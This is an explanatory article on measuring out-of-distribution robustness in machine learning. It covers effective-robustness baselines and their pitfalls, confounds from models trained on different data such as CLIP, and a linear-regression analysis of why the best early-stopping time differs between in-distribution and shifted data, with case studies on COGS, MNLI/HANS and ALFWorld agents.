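The baseline is also an estimate. To show its uncertainty, Taori and colleagues draw 1,000 random samples of the standard models, with repeats allowed, and fit a line to each. Ordinary models still scatter somewhat around even a well-estimated line. On ImageNetV2, where the line fits almost perfectly, GoogLeNet had an effective robustness of +1.0 points and one standard ResNet50 had −0.8, though neither used a robustness technique. NoisyStudent's 1.1 points is therefore weak evidence by itself, while the 2.1 points of the network trained on 11,000 classes is stronger evidence.

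The choice of baseline models can reverse a ranking. If another group of ordinary models gives the baseline logit(OOD) = 0.7 × logit(ID), the expected scores become 82.3% for A and 72.5% for B, so A's effective robustness is +0.7 points and B's is −0.5. On iWildCam, pre-trained models and models trained from scratch fall on different lines, so researchers have to choose a baseline. Camelyon17 shows no clear trend, so no single expected score is meaningful, and researchers should not use effective robustness there.

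Another risk is using the baseline outside the accuracy range of the models used to fit it. The weakest standard model in the 2020 study, AlexNet, had 56.5% ImageNet accuracy, but one ResNet50 trained on blurred images had only 31.9%. NoisyStudent had 88.3%, while no model trained only on the standard training set exceeded 85.4%. In both cases, the expected OOD score depends on extending the line to accuracies where there were no standard models to check it.

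Fitting a single line to all models can badly misjudge robustness on ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. If we fitted a line only to the weaker models and extended it, every stronger model would seem remarkably robust. Taori and colleagues avoided this by fitting separate lines to the weaker and stronger models.

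Weak models can also score high on effective robustness because their accuracy has little room to fall. Suppose our first baseline came from a task with two equally common classes. A model that guesses at random would get 50% on both ID and OOD data. The baseline would predict an OOD accuracy of 37.8%, so the model's effective robustness would be 12.2 points, three times B's. In a milder real example, the ResNet50 trained on blurred images had an effective robustness of 1.3 points on ImageNetV2, slightly higher than NoisyStudent's, despite its much lower accuracy.

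*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) raises a similar objection to average performance drop, a measure of how much accuracy pathology models lose as their training data become more biased. The measure divides the loss by the model's total initial accuracy, including the part it would get by chance and cannot lose. In a two-class task, a model that falls from 55% to 50% has lost all its ability above chance, but only 9% of its total accuracy. By this measure, it seems more robust than a model that falls from 95% to 72.5%, which has lost 24% of its total accuracy but only half its ability above chance.

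Strong models, by contrast, have little room to exceed the baseline. At 99% ID accuracy, our first baseline predicts 97.4% on OOD data, so no model there can have an effective robustness above 2.6 points. Comparing the models on the logit scale partly corrects for this. On that scale, A is 0.11 above the baseline and B is 0.20 above it, so B still leads, but by less than the percentage-point figures suggest. Relative robustness can show that an intervention weakened a model, if the original model is available for comparison. In every case, readers need ID and OOD accuracy as well as ρ.

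Recent criticism concerns the test data used for the baseline. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used OOD test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. They found such groups, which sometimes made up more than half of a test set, even though accuracy on the whole set rose with ID accuracy.

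For example, suppose half of an OOD test set shows cows on grass and the other half shows cows on beaches. As ID accuracy improves, accuracy might rise from 70% to 90% on the grass photographs and fall from 40% to 30% on the beach photographs. Average accuracy would still rise from 55% to 60%. A model with average accuracy above the baseline could therefore be worse than ordinary models on the beach photographs, which may be the ones that matter to its users.

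Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks lack the shifts that would penalize models for using unreliable cues. For example, an OOD test set that shows cows only on grass would not penalize a model for using grass to recognize cows.

### Models trained on different data

The largest apparent gains in effective robustness came from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and from similar models. These models learn to match images with captions from the internet. To classify a photograph, such a model compares it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the best match. This method is called zero-shot classification because the model can do it without training on ImageNet.

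Researchers nevertheless used ImageNet as the ID test set for these models, which gives the models an advantage. A standard classifier is trained on ImageNet, so its ImageNet score benefits from the match between training and test data. ImageNet differs somewhat from a CLIP-style model's training data, so the model scores lower on ImageNet than it would on data like its own training set. The baseline then predicts a lower OOD accuracy for the CLIP-style model than its general ability would justify.

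Suppose a standard classifier and a CLIP-style model both score 70% on an OOD test set. The standard classifier lies on our first baseline, so its ImageNet accuracy is 81.7%. The CLIP-style model, which never trained on ImageNet, scores 75% there. At that ImageNet accuracy, the baseline predicts an OOD accuracy of 62.0%, so the CLIP-style model has an effective robustness of 8 points even though both models have the same OOD accuracy.

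In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that the choice of ID test set can change which models seem more robust. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP-style models trained on YFCC, a large collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNet-V2 as the shifted data. The YFCC models seemed more robust when ImageNet was the ID test set, but the ImageNet models mostly seemed more robust when the ID test set was held-out YFCC images.

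YFCC images have no class labels, so Shi and colleagues assigned them automatically. They searched each image's tags for ImageNet class names and kept the image only if its tags matched exactly one class. This produced a test set of 22,550 images in 451 classes. They made a similar test set from the captions in LAION, a collection of images and text from the web. Such labels are rougher than human ones, but they give each group of models an ID test set that resembles its own training data.

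Instead of choosing one of the ID test sets, they fitted a baseline to two at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b)

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets. The constants w₁, w₂ and b are fitted, and expit turns a logit back into an accuracy. The baseline is now a plane instead of a line, but effective robustness is still the actual OOD accuracy minus the expected OOD accuracy.

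Fitting the plane required models with many combinations of the two ID accuracies, so the training sets included 5% to 50% of each dataset, whole datasets, and mixtures of two datasets in different proportions. The comparison with YFCC used 103 models and the one with LAION used 107. The results below are averages over four OOD test sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Models | Compared with | ρ with ImageNet as the only ID test set | ρ with two ID test sets |
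|---|---|---|---|
| 13 trained on YFCC | ImageNet models | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| 36 trained on ImageNet | YFCC models | −1.57 | +0.07 |
| 14 trained on LAION | ImageNet models | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| 37 trained on ImageNet | LAION models | −5.05 | −0.02 |

The ImageNet models have negative values in the third column because Shi and colleagues fitted the single-test baseline to all the models, not just those trained on ImageNet. With two ID test sets, the YFCC models' apparent advantage shrank by 70%, and the LAION models' apparent advantage disappeared. The plane also predicted OOD accuracy much better than the single-test baseline did. For the LAION comparison on ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.22 to 0.98, and the average error fell from 9.2 points to 1.3.

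The same thing happened with smaller images. Models trained on ImageNet had an effective robustness of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2 when CIFAR-10 was the only ID test set. Adding ImageNet as a second ID test set reduced this to 0.6 points.

Shi and colleagues had used these models to fit the plane, so they also tested models left out of the fit. OpenCLIP models trained on LAION also lost most of their advantage, with average effective robustness falling from 22.6 points with ImageNet as the only ID test set to 1.3 points with two ID test sets. On ImageNet-R, however, they kept 7.5 of their original 39.8 points.

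The result shows that two ID scores are nearly enough to predict these models' OOD accuracy, but training data could still affect robustness. A model's relative scores on ImageNet and LAION largely indicate which data it learned from, so fitting a plane to both scores could remove a real benefit of LAION training along with the false one. Someone who needs a classifier for sketches may still do best with a model trained on a large set of web images, whatever its effective robustness.

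The method also requires access to data similar to each model's training data. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so Shi and colleagues could test only similar models. They also note that the supposedly OOD test sets may be more familiar to models trained on huge web collections than to standard classifiers. Web images are likely to include sketches and paintings, for example.

For models trained on the same data, Shi and colleagues don't recommend replacing the single-test baseline. The two versions often ranked such models similarly, but sometimes disagreed. Among LAION models tested on ImageNet-V2, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.49, where −1 would mean exactly reversed rankings.

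### Question answering

Awadalla and colleagues used effective robustness to compare their question-answering models, with SQuAD as the in-distribution dataset. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. They fitted the baseline to models fine-tuned on the full SQuAD training set with all parameters trainable.

Most choices about the model made no clear difference to effective robustness. Three types of language model followed the same trend after fine-tuning, and size had little influence. Methods that update only a small share of the parameters did no better than full fine-tuning. Nor did RXF and FreeLB, fine-tuning methods meant to improve robustness. Their developers had compared them with only a few models and had not tested them extensively on question answering.

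The exceptions were models with little or no training on SQuAD. Models that answered with no examples, or with a few in the prompt, were well above the baseline on average, as were models fine-tuned on a few examples to write out the answer. Models fine-tuned on equally few examples to mark the answer in the passage stayed close to the baseline. As Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning examples for large GPT models from 16 to 1,024, SQuAD scores rose but effective robustness fell.

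One explanation is that fine-tuning made the models more specialized and damaged some of their general ability. But the objection Shi and colleagues raised about CLIP may apply here too. SQuAD is familiar to a model fine-tuned on it and less so to a model that has seen only a few examples, so a single SQuAD baseline may exaggerate the second model's robustness. Fine-tuning makes SQuAD more familiar, so it would shrink this false advantage and lower measured effective robustness. Awadalla and colleagues did not use a second ID test set, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

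The averages also hide differences between datasets. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with passages from Google searches, models prompted with few or no examples had no robustness advantage, except for GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT. On DROP, which requires reasoning about several facts in a passage, scores rose slowly with SQuAD F1 up to about 70 and quickly above that. As with ImageNet-A, a line fitted only to models below that point would make stronger models seem unusually robust.

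Random variation between runs was less of a problem. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa Large six times, varying the data order and the output layer's starting weights, and its average effective robustness barely changed.

Training length differed between methods. Awadalla and colleagues trained the standard fine-tuned models for two epochs. They trained the corresponding models in which only a small share of the parameters changed for fifteen epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. Effective robustness corrects for any resulting difference in SQuAD score but not for other effects of longer training, and it can itself change during fine-tuning. The two groups followed the same trend, so there is no sign that the extra epochs gave either an advantage, but ruling that out would require comparing checkpoints from the same runs.

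## Why can the best time to stop training differ between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data?

A model's OOD error can change greatly during training while its ID error hardly moves. We can see why in linear regression, where a formula gives the expected error at every moment of training.

### Deriving the error

Suppose a model predicts a building's electricity use from the number of people inside, which varies widely in the training data, and the outdoor temperature, which hardly varies. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. We assume the inputs are uncorrelated in both the training and test data. When training inputs are correlated, we can replace them with uncorrelated combinations, called directions.

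Direction i has variance λ_i in the training data, variance μ_i in the test data, and true weight w_i. There are n training examples, and the outcomes contain noise with variance σ². We assume the variances in the training sample equal those in the population it was drawn from.

Gradient descent starts with every weight at zero and takes very small steps. Training time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so with a step size of 0.1, t = 5 means 50 steps. Each weight approaches the value that best fits the training data, at a rate proportional to λ_i:

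learned weight = (1 − e^(−λ_i t)) × (w_i + ε_i)

Here ε_i is the error that noise in the training data causes. It has mean zero and variance σ²/(nλ_i). The variance is large when an input hardly varies, because the data then contain little information about that input's effect.

To get the expected excess error (the squared error beyond the unavoidable σ²), we subtract the true weight, square the difference, average over the noise, and multiply by the test variance:

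μ_i × [e^(−2λ_i t) × w_i² + (1 − e^(−λ_i t))² × σ²/(nλ_i)]

The first term is the part of the true weight that the model has not yet learned, and it shrinks during training. The second is the noise that the model has fitted, and it grows. The model's total excess error is the sum over all directions. For ID data, μ_i = λ_i. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) gives a more general formula that allows any correlations among the test inputs.

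To find the best time to stop, write a for e^(−λ_i t) and v for σ²/(nλ_i). The bracket becomes a²w_i² + (1 − a)²v, which is smallest when a = v/(w_i² + v). Solving for t gives

best t for direction i = (1/λ_i) × ln(1 + nλ_i w_i²/σ²)

The best stopping time for a single direction does not depend on the test variance μ_i. But training stops for all directions at once, so the best time for the whole model is a compromise that gives more weight to directions with larger μ_i. That time can therefore change when the test variances change.

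### Two cases with the same change in variance

We calculated the numbers below from the formula as an illustration, and they are not experimental results. Occupancy has a variance of 1 in both the training and OOD data. The variance of temperature rises from 0.01 in training to 1 in the OOD data, perhaps because the new building is in a place where temperature changes more with the seasons. We set n = 100, σ² = 1 and w₁ = 1, and vary only the true effect of temperature, w₂.

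| True effect of temperature | Excess error | t = 5 | t = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₂ = 0 | ID | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| w₂ = 0 | OOD | 0.012 | 0.997 |
| w₂ = 2 | ID | 0.046 | 0.020 |
| w₂ = 2 | OOD | 3.63 | 0.997 |

By t = 5, the model has learned the effect of occupancy but has barely begun to learn the effect of temperature. Further training reduces OOD error by nearly three-quarters if temperature matters, but raises it about eightyfold if temperature has no effect, because the model is then only fitting noise.

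Both changes are small relative to the total ID error, because noise adds 1 to every ID error. When w₂ = 0, the measured squared error rises from about 1.010 to 1.020. With 1,000 validation examples and normally distributed noise, each measurement has a standard error of about 0.045. Testing both checkpoints on the same examples reduces the standard error of the difference to about 0.006, which is still more than half of the 0.01 increase.

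If ID error could be measured exactly, it would be a good guide to when to stop, whether w₂ is 0 or 2. When w₂ = 0, ID error is lowest at t = 4.6 and OOD error at t = 3.7, but stopping at 4.6 barely raises OOD error. When w₂ = 2, both errors are lowest at about t = 161. But a developer might see little change in the validation score after t = 5 and pick a stopping point for convenience.

### When even exact ID error is a poor guide

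The best times can also be far apart. Suppose we add ten sensor readings that have no effect on electricity use and, like temperature, have a training variance of 0.01. The true effect of temperature is w₂ = 2. We can then compare a new building where the variance of temperature rises to 1 with another where the variance of each of the ten irrelevant readings rises to 1. All other variances stay the same.

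| Stopping time | ID excess error | OOD, temperature varies more | OOD, irrelevant readings vary more |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 2.9 | 0.050 | 3.79 | **0.058** |
| t = 31 | **0.039** | 2.24 | 0.74 |
| t = 153 | 0.079 | **0.87** | 6.16 |

The bold value in each column is the lowest error at any stopping time, including times not shown. Stopping at the ID optimum is too early for one building and too late for the other. ID validation data cannot help the developer choose between t = 2.9 and t = 153, because the better stopping time depends on which inputs will vary more.

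The conflict arises because the model learns different directions at different speeds, but training stops for all of them at the same time. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) uses nearly the same formula to explain why test error sometimes falls, rises and falls again during training. Each direction has its own U-shaped error curve, and the sum of two such curves can have two low points. The paper shows that giving each direction its own step size can make all the curves reach their minimum together, which lowers the best achievable error. In our model, this would also remove the conflict between ID and OOD data, because the same stopping time would minimize the error in every direction, whatever the test variances. But calculating those step sizes requires the true weights. In neural networks, Heckel and Yilmaz instead adjusted the step sizes of whole layers, which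 removed the second descent and improved the results of early stopping.

So far, the true weights have been the same in the training and test data. If the true weight of a direction is w in training but u in the OOD data, the best fraction of the fitted weight to learn is w²/(w² + v) for the ID data and wu/(w² + v) for the OOD data. For temperature, with w = 2 and v = 1, the best fraction for the ID data is 80%, which training reaches at t = 161. If the true weight is only 1 in the new building, the best fraction there is 40%, and the best time to stop is t = 51. If the true weight there is −2, it is best not to learn this weight. If it is 4, the best fraction is 160%, which training can never reach.

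### Early stopping as regularization

Ridge regression also limits how much noise a linear model fits, by adding a penalty to the training error equal to a constant k times the sum of the squared weights. In our model, it multiplies each fitted weight by λ_i/(λ_i + k), while early stopping multiplies it by 1 − e^(−λ_i t). Both shrink weights most in directions with little training variance. With k = 1/t, the two factors are often close. When λ_i t = 0.05, both are about 0.05, and when λ_i t = 1, they are 0.50 for ridge regression and 0.63 for early stopping.

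Ali and colleagues proved that, at every stopping time t, early-stopped gradient descent's error in estimating the true weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with k = 1/t. They proved the same bound for prediction error, averaged over random true weights with no preferred direction. The prediction bound holds for any test covariance, so it covers OOD data in which only the inputs' distribution has changed. When both methods are tuned optimally, the ratio of gradient descent's error to ridge regression's is between 1 and 1.22. In one simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 inputs, the ratio of the methods' lowest errors in estimating the weights was 1.004.

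A newer comparison of ID error favours early stopping over ridge regression. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with comparable regularization, early stopping's excess error is at most a constant times that of ridge regression on any problem where the linear model is correct. On some problems, ridge regression's excess error is larger than early stopping's by a factor that grows with the sample size, even with the best penalty.

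The link to ridge regression is useful because there is more theory about the best penalty under distribution shift than about the best stopping time. In our model, the best ridge penalty for direction i is σ²/(nw_i²), which depends on neither the training variance nor the test variance. If all the true weights are the same size, the same penalty is therefore best for every direction, whatever the variances. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) proves a more general version for random true weights with no preferred direction, even when there are more inputs than examples. Under these conditions, a developer could tune the penalty on ID data and use it on OOD data. Early stopping lacks this exact property, since the best stopping times for occupancy and temperature are 4.6 and 69 even when both weights equal 1.

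Patil and colleagues consider equal-sized weights unrealistic. With other weights, the best penalty generally depends on the shift. It can be negative, which means the best model shrinks the weights less than ordinary least squares does. If only the distribution of the inputs changes, the best penalty can be negative only when there are more inputs than examples, but if the true weights also change, it can be negative with fewer inputs than examples. In their example the true weights double, as the effect of temperature did above. Early stopping has no equivalent of a negative penalty, because training forever corresponds to a penalty of zero.

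They found the same tendency when they used ridge regression to predict the numerical value of handwritten digits. The best penalty was 1.03 on a test set with all the digits. It fell to 0.48 when they removed the 4s, to zero when they also removed the 3s, and to −0.48 without the 2s. They calculated these values from OOD error, though, and did not propose a way to choose the penalty without it.

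Tuning on ID data works well under other conditions. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2022) studies when ID and OOD error rise and fall together as the ridge penalty changes. In the paper's simplest model, the relation is exactly linear if, for example, the inputs that vary in one dataset include all those that vary in the other. That model assumes unlimited training data and equal training variance in every direction that varies at all, so it excludes the noisy, slowly learned directions that caused the conflict in our example. The paper also proves that the two errors rise and fall together for a broader class of linear models and shifts with limited data. Our example is consistent with these results, but it shows that a developer needs a reason to think such conditions hold before using ID error to choose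 a stopping point.

### Importance weighting fades with long training

Developers who know how the OOD data will differ can use that knowledge in training. Importance weighting, for example, multiplies each training example's loss by the frequency of such examples in the OOD data divided by their frequency in the training data. If foggy photographs make up 10% of the training data but 50% of the OOD data, each foggy photograph gets a weight of 5 and each clear one a weight of about 0.56.

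Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weighting affects neural networks early in training but that the effect fades. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. At first, heavier weights on dogs made the networks label more images as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear relation to the share of images labelled as dogs.

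The best stopping time can differ because training can keep changing a network after it classifies every training example correctly. At that point, the network no longer has to sacrifice some examples to get others right, so importance weights can't change which training mistakes it makes. The usual loss can still fall as the network becomes more confident, and the examples closest to the boundary between the classes come to account for most of the loss. For linear classifiers on separable data, earlier work had proved that the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side, regardless of the importance weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account for deep networks.

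This makes the measured benefit of importance weighting depend on when training stops. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize sentences with the same meaning. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs it labelled as matching took over 100 epochs to settle. Comparing weighted and unweighted training after three epochs could therefore show a clear effect that would be gone after 100. When they used weights to correct for a change in how common each CIFAR-10 class was, the benefit also appeared early and then faded.

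Some training choices preserve the effect of importance weights. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, penalizing large network weights kept part of it, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. The penalty probably has to be strong. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that a small penalty, which hardly affects training accuracy, does not help a broad class of reweighting methods. Changing the loss function is another option. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) reports that importance weights work better with losses that fall more slowly as confidence grows.

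### What the linear model leaves out

Our formula is based on the assumption that the sample variances match the population variances. This is reasonable when there are many more examples than inputs, which is also the condition under which Heckel and Yilmaz prove that their version is accurate. With fewer examples than inputs, the training sample doesn't vary in some directions. Gradient descent starting from zero leaves the weights along those directions at zero, so if the directions matter in the OOD data, changing when training stops can't reduce the resulting error.

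Fine-tuning starts from pre-trained weights rather than from zero, so for a linear model we can adapt the formula by replacing w_i with the difference between the true weight and the pre-trained one. If pre-training got a weight exactly right, fine-tuning can only add noise to it, as when w₂ = 0. But unlike a linear model, a neural network also changes its features during training, and some theories of delayed generalization rely on this change. Momentum, random batches and optimizers that rescale each update can also change the order in which a model learns.

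Classification also differs from regression in that the usual loss keeps falling as a model's weights grow, even after the model has classified every training example correctly. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that stopping early at a suitable time makes both the loss and the error rate approach the best possible values as the sample grows. However, that time depends on facts about the data that a developer doesn't know. According to *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026), rules for choosing the stopping time from the data are best understood for regression, where training and testing use the same loss.

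We can't use the formula to determine how often real networks improve or get worse on OOD data late in training. Even on ID data, the best stopping time varies between networks. In CIFAR-10 experiments, *On Optimal Early Stopping* (2022) found that the best stopping time was earlier for wider and deeper ResNets. If two networks of different sizes are trained for the same number of epochs, one may stop near its best point and the other well past it.

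## Does early stopping on in-distribution data hide out-of-distribution ability?

Early stopping on ID data sometimes hides OOD ability. In several experiments, neural networks kept improving on OOD data long after their ID accuracy had levelled off, so stopping then would have left them much weaker on OOD data. In other experiments, early stopping made no difference or helped.

### A perfect validation score on COGS

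COGS is a semantic parsing task, which means translating English sentences into logical formulas. The formula for "The puppy slept" records that there is a puppy and that it slept. The ID validation sentences resemble the training sentences, while the OOD test sentences combine familiar words and structures in new ways. Kim and Linzen, who released COGS in 2020, reported that a Transformer, the standard type of language network, translated only 35% of the OOD sentences correctly. They measured validation performance every 500 steps and stopped training after five measurements without improvement.

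When Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, switched off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's code and changed nothing else, OOD accuracy rose to 65%. They then trained their own models for 50,000 steps with a fixed learning rate. They also dropped label smoothing, which discourages a model from becoming fully confident, and varied how the model combines its representations of a word and of the word's position.

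| Model | OOD accuracy on COGS |
|---|---|
| Kim and Linzen's model with early stopping | 35% |
| Same code without early stopping | 65% |
| 50,000 steps, no scaling | 62% |
| 50,000 steps, word numbers scaled up | 78% |
| 50,000 steps, position numbers scaled down | 80% |
| 50,000 steps, relative instead of absolute positions | 81% |

Only the rise from 35% to 65% isolates the effect of early stopping, because the later models also differ in other ways. ID validation accuracy could not distinguish the three scaling schemes. It was 100% for all three, although their OOD accuracy differed by up to 18 points.

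The 35% figure also depended on the random seed. When Csordás and colleagues changed the seed in the original code from 1 to 2, OOD accuracy fell to 2.5%. A likely reason is that OOD accuracy was still changing quickly when early stopping ended the runs, so a small difference in stopping time had a large effect on the score. In some of their own configurations, the checkpoint that early stopping would have picked had less than half the OOD accuracy of the final one.

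A weak baseline like this can make a new method look much better than it is. Akyürek and Andreas reported 83% on COGS in 2021 with a more specialized method. That is 48 points above the published Transformer but only 2 points above the best Transformer that Csordás and colleagues trained.

### Why a saturated validation set cannot choose a checkpoint

Suppose "hedgehog" appears in the training sentences only as a subject, as in "The hedgehog slept". A model could learn the general rule that any noun can be a subject or an object, or it could learn which nouns occur in which position. Either would give 100% accuracy on in-distribution validation sentences, because those sentences never use "hedgehog" as an object either. Further training may move the model towards the general rule, but its validation accuracy cannot rise above 100%.

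A patience rule ends the run when validation accuracy stops improving. If accuracy first reaches 100% at step 5,000, training would stop at step 7,500 under Kim and Linzen's settings, after 15% of the 50,000 steps that Csordás and colleagues used.

A larger ID validation set would not solve the problem. A model that gets all 3,000 validation sentences right probably has a true ID error below 0.1%, and one that gets all 30,000 right probably has one below 0.01%. But none of the extra 27,000 sentences would test "hedgehog" as an object.

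The validation loss can keep changing after accuracy reaches 100%, so a developer could use it to choose between checkpoints. But on ID sentences, it then measures only how confident the model is in translations it already gets right. Even on OOD data, loss can be a poor guide to accuracy. Csordás and colleagues measured performance on the OOD sentences in COGS and on CFQ, a similar task that turns questions into database queries, and found that loss and accuracy both rose during training. The loss on wrong answers grew by more than the loss on right answers fell, as in our earlier ten-example calculation. On PCFG, a list-manipulation task, the test loss fell, rose and fell again while accuracy rose throughout.

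Csordás and colleagues therefore recommend choosing checkpoints by accuracy, even for developers who have OOD validation data. They also want benchmarks to include an OOD validation set that is easier than the OOD test set, so that developers can measure progress on OOD data without tuning their models to the test set.

Longer training also seemed to help on PCFG. Earlier work trained for 25 epochs and reported 50% accuracy on sequences longer than those in training. Csordás and colleagues reached 65% after about 237 epochs, which they attribute to the extra training. But their model also scaled its position numbers differently. With the standard scaling and equally long training, accuracy averaged 47% and varied greatly between seeds, so the number of epochs may not explain the whole gain.

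### Rare counterexamples in MNLI

In-distribution accuracy can hide out-of-distribution progress even when it is well below 100%. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a set of 393,000 sentence pairs, to predict whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

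When the second sentence in a pair reuses words from the first, the first often implies the second. For example, "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" implies "The doctor mentioned the manager". A model can therefore do well on MNLI by relying on word overlap, a spurious cue. The HANS test set includes pairs where this cue fails. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first.

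MNLI contains a few such counterexamples. In 727 of the training pairs (fewer than 0.2%), the first sentence contains every word of the second but doesn't imply it. During fine-tuning, average validation accuracy stopped rising around epoch 5. Accuracy on HANS and on validation pairs with high word overlap but no implication kept rising until around epoch 10. The training loss on such pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero.

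The model probably fits these pairs later because they have little influence on each update. With the batch size of 32 that Tu and colleagues used, only about one batch in 17 contains any of the 727 pairs, while far more common pairs keep pushing the model towards using word overlap. Once the model classifies the common pairs confidently, they contribute little to the loss, and the counterexamples make up more of it. Our linear model learned the effect of outdoor temperature late for a similar reason.

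This late learning barely changes average validation accuracy. If a model went from getting every pair of this rare kind wrong to getting them all right, its average accuracy would rise by less than 0.2 points.

Tu and colleagues tested how much the counterexamples mattered by removing pairs without an implication from the training set, starting with those with the most word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, and removing 6.4% left most pre-trained models close to chance. Removing the same number of random pairs did little harm. BERT's late improvement on HANS therefore seems to come from learning a rare pattern in the training data, and a model can't learn such a pattern from data that lack it, however long it trains.

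In earlier work, BERT Base scored 84.0% on MNLI and 53.8% on HANS. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned it for 20 epochs and obtained 84.5% and 62.5%. Their HANS result had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across five seeds, and other differences between the two studies may have contributed to the gain. Still, the 8.7-point gain on HANS is about as large as the gain from switching to BERT Large, which has three times as many parameters and scored 71.4%. A difference in fine-tuning time between two studies could easily hide the benefit of a larger model or be mistaken for it.

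Tu and colleagues also chose their final checkpoints by ID accuracy, but only after training for all 20 epochs. When ID accuracy is nearly flat, small fluctuations determine which checkpoint scores highest, and it may well be a late one. A patience rule would probably have stopped training before it reached those late checkpoints. Choosing by ID accuracy after a long run is therefore less likely to miss late OOD gains, although the choice of checkpoint is then partly luck.

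Longer fine-tuning helped less with paraphrase detection, where the model had to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The OOD test, PAWS, uses pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" Accuracy rose only from 33.5% in earlier work to 36.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

The training set had 247 counterexamples of this kind, and they are hard to learn from. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on about 12,000 PAWS pairs, accuracy rose slowly to around 90%. The same number of HANS pairs, which come from a handful of templates, quickly brought every model to 100%. A few hundred counterexamples may be enough to learn a simple pattern but too few for a subtle one, and training on them for more epochs doesn't add variety.

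### Late stopping in object recognition

The delay also occurs in image recognition. *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations and illuminations* (Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues, 2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on four datasets: handwritten digits in different positions, toy vehicles and computer-generated cars seen from different angles, and household objects under different lighting. The training images showed each category under only some conditions. For example, a network might see a cup in three kinds of lighting and a metal basket in a different set of three. The OOD test would then show each object in the two remaining kinds.

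Sakai and colleagues compared networks trained for 100 epochs, by which point in-distribution accuracy had levelled off, with networks trained for 1,000, an approach they call late stopping. They did this on each dataset with low, medium and high shares of the possible combinations in the training data. Out-of-distribution accuracy was higher after 1,000 epochs in 9 of the 12 cases, by as much as 22.2 points.

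This comparison doesn't isolate the length of training, because Sakai and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for the short and long runs, which may therefore have used different rates. They also chose it by OOD accuracy in a separate trial, which a developer without labelled OOD data could not do. The accuracy curves within single runs are better evidence. In one of the lighting experiments, for example, OOD accuracy kept rising long after ID accuracy had levelled off.

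Sakai and colleagues suggest that the networks improve because individual units come to respond to one category under any condition. They measured this with a score that is high when a unit responds to one category about equally in every orientation or lighting condition. Across all their experiments, the score was strongly correlated with OOD accuracy. But late stopping raised the score in only 6 of the 12 cases. OOD accuracy improved in 5 of those 6 and in 4 of the other 6. With so few cases, this is weak evidence that such units explain the benefit of late stopping.

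Even longer delays occur in structural grokking, where a model generalizes to new sentence structures long after its ID accuracy has levelled off.

### Language-model agents in ALFWorld

*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of validation score can matter more than the choice of validation data when training language-model agents. The experiments used ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent reads descriptions of its surroundings and types commands. Ferraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on successful solutions to three kinds of task, such as cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They then tested the model on new tasks of the same kinds and on three other kinds, such as heating an object before putting it somewhere.

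During 50 epochs of training, the validation loss reached its minimum within the first few epochs and then rose steadily, but the agent's success rate often kept rising on both familiar and new kinds of task. In several settings, OOD success was highest near the end of training. Ferraz and colleagues saw the same pattern in ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simple science experiments. Longer fine-tuning also improved OOD performance in Ren and colleagues' eight-epoch runs on mathematics solutions, described earlier.

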